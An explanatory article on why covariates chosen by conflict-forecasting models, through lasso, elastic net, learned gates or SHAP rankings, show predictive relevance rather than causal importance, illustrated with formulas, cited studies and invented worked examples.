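# Predictive relevance and causal importance: why the covariates a forecasting model selects do not reveal structural drivers

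## What do predictive relevance and causal importance mean?

A variable has predictive relevance if knowing it improves forecasts of an outcome, and causal importance if changing it would change the outcome. A variable can have one without the other. A falling barometer reading helps forecast storms, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather, because a drop in air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. The two properties are easier to confuse when the variables are national income or population and the outcome is war. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that their model of conflict deaths gave population and economic activity almost no weight, and warned against "conflating predictive relevance with causal importance".

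A covariate, also called a predictor or feature, is an input variable that a model uses to predict an outcome. The forecast horizon, written *h*, is how far ahead the model predicts. In conflict forecasting, the outcome is often the number of people killed in a country in one month, and *h* might range from one to twelve months. A lagged outcome is an earlier value of the outcome, such as last month's deaths, used as a covariate. A structural factor is a condition that changes slowly or not at all over the period the data cover, such as national income, terrain, institutions or distance to the capital. A country's monthly death toll can go from zero to several hundred from one month to the next, while its terrain stays the same and its income barely changes.

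### The two definitions

Let $Y_{t+h}$ be the outcome *h* periods after the forecast date *t*. Let $X_t$ be the covariate in question, and $Z_t$ everything else the forecaster knows at that date, lagged outcomes included. Write $R_h(Z)$ for the smallest expected squared error that any forecasting rule *f* can reach from *Z* alone. The predictive relevance of *X* is the fall in that error when *X* joins the information set:

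$$PR_h(X \mid Z) = R_h(Z) - R_h(Z, X), \qquad R_h(Z) = \min_f E\big[(Y_{t+h} - f(Z_t))^2\big]$$

Under squared error the best forecast is the conditional mean, so the same quantity equals $E\big[(E[Y_{t+h} \mid Z_t, X_t] - E[Y_{t+h} \mid Z_t])^2\big]$. This is the average squared change in the best forecast from knowing *X*, and it is zero if *X* never changes the forecast. In linear regression, dividing it by the variance of the outcome gives the gain in R² (the share of the variance that the model accounts for) from adding *X* to a model that already has all the other covariates. Darlington called this gain the "usefulness" of a variable, according to Grömping's (2007) review, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*.

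Predictive relevance therefore depends on several things, most importantly *Z*, the information the forecaster already has. If a forecaster already has a good reading from one barometer, a second barometer beside it adds almost nothing, although it would have been just as useful if it had come first. The horizon also matters, since today's air pressure helps predict tomorrow's weather but hardly helps at all with next month's. The places and years over which the expectation is taken matter too, as does the error measure, since squared error puts heavy weight on the few largest wars. In practice, forecasters don't have the best possible rule *f*, only a model trained on limited data, and adding a covariate to such a model can make its forecasts worse. Ablation (removing a covariate and measuring how much the error grows) and SHAP values (a covariate's averaged share of a prediction) both describe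 a trained model of this kind.

Causal importance is the change in the outcome when someone changes the factor:

$$CI_h(x \to x') = E[Y_{t+h} \mid do(X_t = x')] - E[Y_{t+h} \mid do(X_t = x)]$$

The *do* notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting *X* to a value from observing that *X* has that value. A storm is likely when a barometer reading is low, but pushing the needle down does not change the probability of a storm. *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) similarly describes causal factors as those "whose manipulation changes the outcome".

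This quantity depends on the size of the change and its starting point, the population, how long the change lasts, and how much time the effect has to work. For structural factors, it also depends on which intervention produces the change. A country can become richer through oil or through factory wages, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on violence. *Z* does not appear in the formula because the effect of an intervention does not depend on what a forecaster knows. Researchers who estimate the effect from observational data may still need to include other covariates, but they do so to remove bias rather than to reduce forecast error.

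Mistaking predictive relevance for causal importance can be expensive. Schooling and Jones give the example of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the so-called good cholesterol, which predicts heart disease well. Researchers long assumed it was a target for treatment and developed a new class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, which failed. Later evidence suggested that HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease without causing it.

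### Confounders, mediators and proxies

In the diagram below, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The diagram is an illustrative assumption, not a summary of the evidence on poverty and war.

```
night-time light <---- poverty ----------> future violence
                          |                      ^
                          v                      |
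                   recent violence --------------+
```

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of recent violence on future violence. Poverty affects both, so it is a confounder, a common cause of the covariate and the outcome. Part of the association between them would exist even if recent violence had no effect on future violence, because poor countries have more violence in every period. Schooling and Jones use the example of smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer without causing it.

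Suppose instead that the researcher wants to estimate the effect of poverty. Recent violence is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. Holding it constant removes the part of the effect that runs along the lower path and leaves only the part along the direct arrow. Schooling and Jones describe the same problem in estimating the effect of alcohol on stroke. Drinking probably raises blood pressure, which in turn may cause stroke, so adjusting for blood pressure would hide some of alcohol's effect.

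Night-time light, which satellites record and conflict datasets often include as a measure of economic activity, is a proxy in this diagram. It has no arrow to violence, and it predicts violence only because it is correlated with poverty. Switching on street lamps would change the covariate without changing the violence.

The role of recent violence changed when the causal question changed, though the diagram stayed the same. A forecaster is not asking a causal question, so needs none of these labels. Schooling and Jones say that confounding and mediation do not apply to predictive models at all. By the definition above they are right, because predictive relevance depends only on whether the covariate lowers the error.

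If the direct arrow from poverty to future violence is removed, poverty acts only through recent violence. A forecaster with a full record of recent violence then gains nothing from poverty, so its predictive relevance is zero, but reducing poverty early enough would still reduce violence. Grömping makes the general point with two causal models that imply the same linear regression on three covariates. In the first, *X*₁ influences the outcome through the other two. In the second, *X*₁ and *X*₂ swap places, and *X*₁ has no effect once its direct arrow to the outcome is removed. The regression coefficient of *X*₁ is zero in both cases. Someone who only wants predictions can drop *X*₁ either way, but someone deciding where to intervene would be wrong to drop it if the first model is true, and they cannot tell from the regression output which model is true.

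### Granger causality

The word "cause" also appears in a well-known definition that concerns prediction only. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a testable way to decide the direction of causality between two related economic series. Under the definition that came out of this work, a series *X* Granger-causes a series *Y* if the past of *X* improves the forecast of the next value of *Y*, beyond what all other available information, including the past of *Y* itself, already provides. With $Y^t$, $Z^t$ and $X^t$ for the histories up to time *t*, the condition is

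$$R_1(Y^t, Z^t) - R_1(Y^t, Z^t, X^t) > 0$$

This is predictive relevance one step ahead, except that it uses the whole history of *X* instead of only its latest value and gives a yes or no instead of a magnitude.

*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes two principles behind Granger causality: a cause comes before its effect, and it carries information about the effect that is not available elsewhere. It is reasonable to expect both of many causes, but they are not enough to identify causes. Barometer readings satisfy both when the information set has no other record of air pressure, so they Granger-cause storms. If the set includes a direct and accurate record of pressure, they no longer do. Granger's ideal was to condition on everything knowable, but in practice the investigator chooses what to include, and a different choice can reverse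 the conclusion. According to a review, *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), the conclusion can also depend on the error measure and on the class of forecasting functions, such as whether only linear ones are allowed.

Granger recognized part of this problem. His 1969 paper attributes many cases of apparent instantaneous causality to slow recording of data or too narrow a set of candidate variables. MathWorld calls Granger causality "predictive rather than structural or interventional", which seems right. A series with no effect on the outcome can pass the test because of an omitted common cause. Conversely, in the diagram without its direct arrow, poverty would fail the test once recent violence entered the information set, even though it is a cause.

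### Three senses in which a variable can be important

Even researchers who use "important" in a causal sense may mean different things by it. The political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished three senses in a 1982 book on regression, and Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, gives the measure for each. Theoretical importance is a factor's potential effect, or how much the outcome changes per unit of the factor, and its measure is the raw coefficient *b*. Level importance is the factor's contribution to the average level of the outcome, which is *b* times the factor's mean. Dispersion importance is the factor's contribution to the spread of the outcome. Achen proposed measuring it with the standardised coefficient, which is *b* times the standard deviation of the factor divided by that of the outcome.

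An invented example shows how much predictive relevance and causal importance can differ. In two groups of countries, each extra percentage point of poverty causes 0.2 additional violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. The poverty rate averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points in group A, and 40% with a standard deviation of 1 point in group B. The violent death rate has a standard deviation of 4 per 100,000 in both groups.

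| Sense of importance | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential effect | *b* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the level | *b* × mean of *X* | 4 | 8 |
| Contribution to the spread | *b* × sd(*X*) / sd(*Y*) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Poverty is equally harmful per point in both groups. It accounts for twice as many deaths in group B (if the straight line holds all the way down to zero poverty, which is a strong assumption), but it explains far less of the differences between countries there. Predictive relevance corresponds to the last row. Adding a covariate that is unrelated to the others lowers the expected squared error by *b*² times its variance, which is 1.0 in group A and 0.04 in group B. Poverty is therefore 25 times less useful to a forecaster in group B, where it hardly varies.

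Achen thought that dispersion importance was usually of little interest, even though it was what most people reported. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, similarly objects that standardised coefficients mix the strength of a relationship with the variance of the factor. In King's example, three data points give a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth point on the fitted line, far to the right, leaves the slope unchanged but nearly doubles the standardised coefficient.

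Not everyone shares the complaint. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, defines the term as a variable's contribution to model fit and regards dispersion as the more useful basis in linear regression. *Beyond the Stars* (Sterck 2016) reports a survey of economists in which a large majority took "economic importance" to mean a variable's contribution to deviations in the level of the outcome. A ranking of "important variables" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which sense is meant. The rankings that forecasting models produce nearly always measure contribution to fit.

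### Explaining and predicting as different kinds of modelling

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) extends the distinction from single variables to the whole process of building a model. It defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. An explanatory modeller starts from a theory about concepts such as poverty or trust, finds measurable variables to represent them, and cares about the fitted function because it is supposed to match the theory. A predictive modeller is interested in the measurements themselves and can use any function that forecasts them well.

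Shmueli lists four differences that follow. An explanatory model represents causation, where a predictive one needs only association. Theory dictates the form of the explanatory model, while the predictive one often takes its form from the data. Explanatory work looks back, testing hypotheses that already exist, and predictive work looks forward to cases not yet seen. The remaining difference concerns error. For a new observation, the expected squared error of a fitted model $\hat f$ is

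$$EPE = \sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error that even the correct model would make, the bias comes from having the wrong model, and the last term comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling tries above all to keep the bias small. Predictive modelling minimises the sum, and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more. This is why, as Shmueli shows, a wrong model can predict better than the true one.

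Researchers in explanatory fields also confuse prediction with causal explanation. Shmueli reports that, of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, 52 empirical papers made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. Many of the rest seem to have assumed that a good causal explanation would also forecast well.

In the invented countries of group B, leaving poverty out of the model adds 0.04 to the expected squared error. Keeping it means estimating its coefficient, which in an ordinary regression adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$ to the error, or about 16/100 = 0.16 with a hundred observations. Dropping poverty from the model therefore improves the forecasts, even though poverty causes deaths in every country in the group. Keeping it gives better forecasts only with more than about 400 observations.

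## How does a forecasting model choose and rank its covariates?

Whether to keep poverty in the model for group B was a decision about one covariate, but forecasters usually have hundreds of candidates. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, used more than 700 candidate covariates for each country and at most 368 months of data. With more covariates than months, ordinary regression can fit the past perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which would forecast badly. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on the weights that shrinks them and sets some to zero.

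### How a penalty sets weights to zero

The best-known version is the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator). It chooses the weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

The first term is half the average squared error on the training data. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead, and the elastic net mixes the two by replacing the second term with

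$$\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_{j}|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j}\beta_j^2\Big]$$

The elastic net is the lasso when α = 1 and ridge regression when α = 0. Forecasters normally standardise each covariate before fitting, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units of measurement.

To see where the zeros come from, suppose that the covariates are standardised and uncorrelated, and let *b* be the weight that ordinary regression would give to one of them. The lasso then solves a separate small problem for each covariate, which is to minimise ½(*b* − β)² + λ|β|. Moving β a tiny distance *d* away from zero lowers the error term by about |*b*|*d* and adds λ*d* to the penalty. If |*b*| is no larger than λ, the move does not pay, and the best weight is exactly zero. Otherwise the weight is *b* moved towards zero by λ:

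$$\hat\beta = \text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Ridge regression never produces a zero in this way. Its penalty depends on the square of the weight, which is negligible for a tiny weight, so moving slightly away from zero always improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The result is *b*/(1 + λ). The elastic net subtracts αλ and then divides by 1 + λ(1 − α). *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) uses α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 in one of its models of US inflation. With uncorrelated covariates, those settings would turn a weight of 0.50 into 0.43 and a weight of 0.04 into zero.

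After standardisation, *b* is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the covariate, not a one-unit change. In the invented countries, each point of poverty causes the same number of deaths in groups A and B, but poverty has *b* = 1.0 in group A and *b* = 0.2 in group B. A lasso with λ = 0.3 therefore gives poverty a weight of 0.7 in group A and drops it in group B.

### How forecast error sets the penalty

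The forecaster still has to choose λ. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, describe regularisation, with its strength chosen empirically, as the structure common to many prediction algorithms. The standard way to choose λ is cross-validation. The forecaster divides the data into parts, usually five to ten, sets one aside, fits the model to the rest with a range of values of λ, and measures the error of each fit on the part left out. The forecaster repeats this for every part and picks the λ with the lowest average error.

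Mullainathan and Spiess point out that cross-validation works because we can compare a forecast with what happened. We can't check a causal effect this way, so cross-validation can't select a model for keeping the true causes.

In the conflict model, Attinà and colleagues pair each month's covariates with the change in deaths *k* months later, for *k* from two to seven. They fit a separate elastic net, with α = 0.5, for every country and every value of *k*. For each fit, they try a grid of penalties and choose the one with the smallest forecast error in the training period, provided the model explains a minimum share of the variation, such as 50% or 75%. The covariates selected for a country can therefore differ with *k*.

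The number of covariates selected also depends on convention. Under the "one standard-error rule", for example, the analyst chooses the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, which usually leaves fewer covariates. Mullainathan and Spiess describe guidance of this kind as rather ad hoc.

### Learned gates

DynAttn, the conflict model introduced at the start, is a neural network, and its selection step works on the inputs. Iacus and colleagues multiply each standardised covariate *j* by a gate, a learned non-negative number, before the network processes the past months of data. The gate is

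$$g_j = \max\big(\text{softplus}(\gamma_j) - \epsilon,\ 0\big), \qquad \text{softplus}(\gamma) = \log(1 + e^{\gamma}), \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001$$

where $\gamma_j$ is an unrestricted number that training adjusts. Softplus is always positive, so subtracting ε is what allows a gate to reach exactly zero, which happens when $\gamma_j$ falls below about −9.2. The training objective adds an elastic net penalty on the gates, $\lambda\big(\alpha\sum_j g_j + (1-\alpha)\sum_j g_j^2\big)$, to the forecasting loss. As with the lasso, a gate shrinks if the saving in penalty is larger than the loss of fit.

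A covariate whose gate is exactly zero cannot affect the forecast, but the size of a positive gate is harder to interpret. The gated covariates next pass through a layer of ordinary weights, which the published objective does not penalise. Halving a covariate's gate and doubling its weights in that layer would leave the forecast unchanged and lower the penalty, so a covariate with a small gate can still have a considerable effect on the forecast.

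Iacus and colleagues train a separate model for each country, but within a country all twelve monthly horizons share one set of gates. They found that separate gates for each horizon gave the model too many parameters for such sparse data and made the gates drift. Because the gates are shared, they cannot show whether a covariate is more useful for forecasting twelve months ahead than one month ahead.

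They then rank the gates and retain the top 10% of the positive ones. The country model has 123 covariates, so this leaves about twelve at most, and only these receive the ablation and elasticity scores described below. A covariate just outside the top 10% has no score, which is different from a score of zero. The cut is also relative, so it retains covariates even in a country where every gate is close to zero.

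### Tree splits

Tree-based models select covariates through splits rather than weights. A regression tree divides the data in two at some value of one covariate, such as infant mortality above or below 50 per 1,000, then divides each part again, and predicts the average outcome in each final group. *Is Big Data a Big Deal for Applied Microeconomics?* explains that the trees in a random forest grow by making, at each step, the split that most reduces the sum of squared residuals. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random subset of the covariates. Gradient boosting instead adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors.

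Limiting the depth of a tree restricts how many covariates it can use, as the penalty does. A tree four levels deep has at most 15 splits, and a covariate that is a close second at every split never appears in the tree. A random forest considers only a random subset of the covariates at each split, so it can choose such a covariate when the usual best one is not in the subset.

### Scores computed after fitting

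Analysts who want a ranking usually score the covariates after fitting the model. Five scores are common, and they measure different things.

Ablation without refitting switches a covariate off in the finished model and measures how much the error grows. Iacus and colleagues do this by forcing the gate to zero. With $SE_\tau$ for the squared error at evaluation date τ and $SE_\tau^{(-j)}$ for the error with covariate *j* switched off, their score is

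$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{SE_\tau^{(-j)} - SE_\tau}{SE_\tau}$$

The formula divides by the error at each date, so dates that the model happened to forecast almost perfectly can dominate the average. The published charts also divide each score by the largest one in the same country, so a plotted value of 0.4 means 40% of that country's top score, not a 40% increase in error.

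Ablation with refitting, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, removes the covariate and trains the model again, so the remaining covariates can compensate for its loss. It comes closer to measuring predictive relevance than ablation without refitting, which measures how much a particular trained model depends on the covariate.

Permutation importance shuffles one covariate's values across the dataset and measures the resulting loss of accuracy. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, object that shuffling a time series destroys its autocorrelation, the dependence of each value on earlier ones. Shuffling can also pair one country's income with another country's child mortality, and a model's forecasts for combinations absent from its training data may be of little interest.

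A SHAP value is a covariate's share of one prediction, averaged over the orders in which covariates could be added. If $V(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the covariates in the set *S* are known, the share of covariate *j* is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi \cup \{j\}) - V(S_\pi)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all *p*! orders π, and $S_\pi$ is the set of covariates that come before *j* in that order. Rankings usually average the absolute value of $\phi_j$ over many predictions. Because SHAP divides up the prediction and not its accuracy, a covariate can have a large value in a model that forecasts badly. The same averaging can also divide up the variance that the covariates explain, with $V(S)$ as the variance explained by the set *S*.

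Elasticity is the percentage change in the forecast when one covariate rises by a fixed percentage. Iacus and colleagues use 10%, but their formula applies the increase to standardised values, which measure distance from the covariate's past mean. Multiplying such a value by 1.1 moves the covariate further from its mean, so a covariate below its mean falls and one at its mean does not change. The result therefore does not measure how the forecast responds to a 10% rise in, say, national income.

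A small invented example shows how much the rankings can differ. The outcome is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 + 0.4X_3$ plus noise, and a model has learned exactly these weights. All three covariates have mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is unrelated to both.

| Score | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation with refitting (rise in squared error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
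| Ablation without refitting (rise in squared error) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Share of explained variance, averaged over orders | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

$X_3$ ranks first in the first row and last in the others. When the analyst removes $X_1$ and refits the model, the weight of $X_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which compensates for most of the lost accuracy. Without refitting, $X_2$ keeps its old weight, and the error grows five times as much as it does with refitting.

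Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which averaging over orders gives positive scores to covariates that the forecast doesn't need. In their causal chain, $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and $X_3$ affects the outcome, with an independent random disturbance of variance 1 at each step. A forecaster who knows $X_3$ gains nothing from the other two, so ablation with refitting scores the three covariates 0, 0 and 1. The average over orders gives them 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ improve the forecast in the orders where they are added before $X_3$.

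Neither set of scores matches the causal effects. Raising either $X_1$ or $X_3$ by one unit raises the outcome by one unit. According to García-García and colleagues, standard SHAP describes the correlations a model uses, which need not be causal, though researchers have proposed causal versions.

### Correlated covariates and unstable selections

If two covariates are exact copies and the best total weight is 1, the lasso penalty is the same whether one covariate gets all the weight or they split it. If they are nearly identical, small random differences in the sample determine which one the model keeps. The ridge penalty is lower when the weight is split, because two weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. Attinà and colleagues chose an equal mixture of the two penalties partly for this reason. They then ranked the selected covariates with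 a random forest, so a covariate dropped in the first step could not appear in the final ranking.

Mullainathan and Spiess used the lasso to predict house values from 150 variables in the American Housing Survey, fitting it separately on ten parts of the data with about 5,000 homes each. The lasso left out more than half the variables every time, but which ones it left out changed from part to part, with few stable patterns, while prediction accuracy stayed roughly constant. Variables such as floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information, so very different selections can predict equally well. In ordinary regression, this ambiguity would appear as large standard errors. The lasso gives no standard error for a coefficient it sets to zero, and a valid one is hard to construct because it must account for the selection step.

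The same thing can happen to SHAP rankings. Agyekum and Obese trained a random forest to forecast US consumer price inflation three months ahead from nine covariates, first with the figures available at the time and then with the revised figures. The typical error hardly changed (from 0.92 to 0.90 percentage points), but PCE inflation, which is based on a second consumer price index, moved from sixth place to first, and its average absolute SHAP value rose from 0.04 to 0.78. The value for current consumer price inflation fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

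Agyekum and Obese attribute the change to large revisions of the PCE figures. Some of the revisions they report look too large to be real, including one of 11 percentage points in a series whose annual rate peaked at around 7% in this period. These reported revisions may partly reflect changes in the index's base year. Even so, the two price measures are closely correlated, and replacing one with the other could leave the forest's accuracy almost unchanged.

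Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether short lists of predictors are justified. Their statistical model allows each weight to be zero with some probability and shrinks the others, estimating both the probability and the amount of shrinkage from the data. Of the six well-known economic datasets they studied, only one, on murder rates in US states, clearly favoured a short list. For growth in US industrial production, the best-fitting models used roughly 30 of 130 indicators, but the data did not determine which 30. The dataset closest to the structural factors of conflict research contains 60 social, institutional and geographical characteristics of 90 countries for predicting economic growth, and it favoured including all of them. Giannone and colleagues call the impression that only a few predictors matter an "illusion of sparsity".

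In simulations by Giannone and colleagues, the lasso often made the list of relevant covariates look shorter than it was. When all 100 covariates had an effect, many of the effects were small, and the lasso set these to zero even though together they had real predictive power. The results depend on an assumption about how the non-zero effects are distributed. Giannone and colleagues also found that a truly short list can look long if its members are highly correlated with many irrelevant covariates. But their model forecast better than the sparse alternatives on all six datasets, which counts in its favour.

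The lasso does recover the true covariates under some conditions. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed that, apart from a technicality, what they call the irrepresentable condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right set as the sample grows. If *S* is the set of covariates with non-zero weights $\beta_S$, then every covariate $x_j$ outside it must satisfy

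$$\big|\,\text{sign}(\beta_S)^{\top}(X_S^{\top}X_S)^{-1}X_S^{\top}x_j\big| < 1$$

For each irrelevant covariate, take the coefficients from regressing it on the true covariates, with the sign reversed for any true covariate that has a negative weight. These coefficients must sum to between −1 and 1.

This condition is easy to break. Suppose two unrelated causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each raise the outcome by one unit per standard deviation. A proxy $X_3$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.6 with each cause. Regressing the proxy on the two causes gives coefficients that add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. The proxy is more strongly related to the outcome than either cause is, because it reflects both. For any λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso keeps only the proxy and drops both causes. For any smaller positive λ, it keeps all three. More data does not help, because these results follow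 from the true correlations, not from sampling error. Mullainathan and Spiess consider the assumptions strong, and take the instability in their housing example as a sign that the assumptions do not hold there.

Zheng and Raskutti note that leave-one-covariate-out scores can become unreliable when covariates are strongly dependent, while averages over orders are stable but give credit to redundant covariates. They propose taking the minimum over the orders instead. In their chain, this gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, which correctly marks the first two covariates as redundant for prediction. In their simulations, the method selected covariates more accurately and more stably than the lasso or leave-one-covariate-out.

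## Why does a slow factor get a low weight at a short horizon?

The lasso dropped poverty in the invented countries of group B because poverty hardly varied among them. But a structural factor can also get a low weight when it varies widely between countries and accounts for half the variance of the outcome. An invented system that can be solved by hand shows how.

Suppose that violence in country *i* changes from month to month according to

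$$y_{i,t+1} = 0.9\,y_{i,t} + 0.1\,s_i + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here $s_i$ is a structural factor, say poverty, which never changes and has variance 1 across many countries. The last term is random noise with variance 0.19, independent from month to month. Both *y* and *s* measure distance from the average country, so they can be negative.

If poverty in one country rose by one unit and stayed there, violence would be 0.1 higher the next month. The month after that, nine-tenths of the increase would remain and poverty would add another 0.1, making 0.19. The total effect after *h* months is $1 - 0.9^h$. It is 0.72 after a year and approaches 1 in the long run.

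Each country's violence therefore fluctuates around its own value of *s*, so $y = s + u$, where the fluctuation *u* follows $u_{t+1} = 0.9\,u_t + e_{t+1}$. The variance *v* of *u* satisfies *v* = 0.81*v* + 0.19, so *v* = 1. The variance of *y* is then 2, and half of it comes from the structural factor.

### The best forecast at each horizon

After *h* months, $0.9^h$ of today's fluctuation remains, so violence will be $s + 0.9^h u_t$ plus new noise. Since $u_t = y_t - s$, the best forecast is

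$$\hat y_{t+h} = 0.9^h\,y_t + (1 - 0.9^h)\,s$$

The forecast's expected squared error is $1 - 0.81^h$. The weight on *s* equals the effect that a one-unit change in *s* today would have after *h* months. At *h* = 1 the weight is 0.1, because the change in poverty has had only one month to take effect.

Suppose two countries have the same violence this month, *y* = 0, but one has *s* = 1 and the other has *s* = −1. Their forecasts for next month are 0.1 and −0.1, a small difference compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.44. Their forecasts for twelve months ahead are 0.72 and −0.72.

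Now suppose that the forecaster does not know *s*. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the best forecast from $y_t$ alone is $y_t$ times the covariance of $y_{t+h}$ and $y_t$, divided by the variance of $y_t$. That multiplier is $(1 + 0.9^h)/2$, and the expected squared error is $2 - (1 + 0.9^h)^2/2$. Subtracting the error of the forecast that uses both gives the predictive relevance of *s*:

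$$PR_h(s \mid y_t) = \frac{(1 - 0.9^h)^2}{2}$$

This is the square of the weight on *s* times the variance of *s* that remains once $y_t$ is known, which is one half.

| Horizon *h* | Weight on *y* | Weight on *s* | Error from *y* alone | Error from *y* and *s* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.505 | 0.469 | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.827 | 0.718 | 13.3% |
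| 12 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.178 | 0.920 | 21.9% |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.417 | 0.994 | 29.9% |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 33.3% |

A forecaster who knew *s* but had no record of violence would have an error of 1 at every horizon, compared with 2 for someone who knew neither. So *s* lowers the error by 1 when it is the only covariate, but by 0.005 at *h* = 1 when the model already includes current violence.

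### What the lasso does with this system

We can apply the lasso to the true variances and covariances instead of a sample, which removes sampling error from the example. After standardisation, current violence has a covariance of $(1 + 0.9^h)/\sqrt{2}$ with the outcome, and *s* has a covariance of 1 at every horizon. If we start with a penalty λ so strong that both weights are zero and then lower it, the covariate with the larger covariance enters first. The other enters once its covariance with the unexplained part of the outcome reaches λ.

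| Horizon *h* | λ at which *y* enters | λ at which *s* enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.343 | 0.171 |
| 6 | 1.083 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 1.011 | 0.972 |
| 9 | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 0.682 | 1.000 |

At *h* = 1, the lasso keeps the structural factor *s* only if the penalty is below about 0.171, roughly an eighth of the penalty at which current violence enters. The structural factor enters first from *h* = 9, the first horizon at which $1 + 0.9^h$ is smaller than $\sqrt{2}$. With λ = 0.5, the weights on standardised violence and *s* are 0.84 and 0 at one month, but 0.11 and 0.42 at twelve months.

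The causal process is the same in every row. Lowering *s* by one unit in every country would eventually lower average violence by 1, whichever horizon the forecaster chose. With unlimited data, cross-validation would choose a penalty close to zero and keep *s* even at *h* = 1. But with limited data, the penalty can easily be strong enough to remove *s*, and the forecasts would be only slightly less accurate.

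### The lagged outcome already contains the factor's past effect

A country with a high *s* has usually had high violence for a long time, so its current violence is partly a proxy for *s*. When the forecaster leaves *s* out, the weight on current violence rises from 0.90 to 0.95 at *h* = 1 and from 0.28 to 0.64 at *h* = 12. More than half of the twelve-month weight is therefore due to this proxy effect. That share approaches 100% as the horizon grows, because the effect of today's fluctuation fades to zero.

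Most forecasters also have earlier values of the outcome, which reveal more about *s*. Each change from one month to the next provides another noisy measurement, because $y_{t+1} - 0.9\,y_t$ equals 0.1*s* plus noise. After *n* such changes, the variance of *s* that remains unknown is

$$V_n = \frac{1}{2 + n \times 0.01/0.19}$$

if the forecaster knows the coefficients of the system. With ten years of monthly data, $V_n$ falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Adding *s* then lowers the error by only 0.6% at *h* = 1 and 6.3% at *h* = 12, compared with 2.6% and 21.9% before. A longer record of violence makes poverty look less useful, though its effect on violence is the same.

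Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, found a similar pattern in local data from Colombia and Indonesia. They predicted violence a year ahead from hundreds of covariates and measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen place where the event happens than to one where it does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives their results for places with five or more violent incidents in a year.

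| Covariates in the model | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any conflict occurred the year before | 0.808 | 0.748 |
| Detailed history of violence | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| Only traits that do not change in the data | 0.920 | 0.875 |
| Everything | 0.935 | 0.916 |

Terrain, remoteness and other fixed traits predict these hot spots almost as well as the detailed history does. Yet a model that already has the history gains at most 0.011 from all the other covariates together. The single indicator for the previous year predicts them much worse than the history does, as one noisy measurement would in the worked system. Part of that difference may arise because the histories also record deaths, damage and which groups took part.

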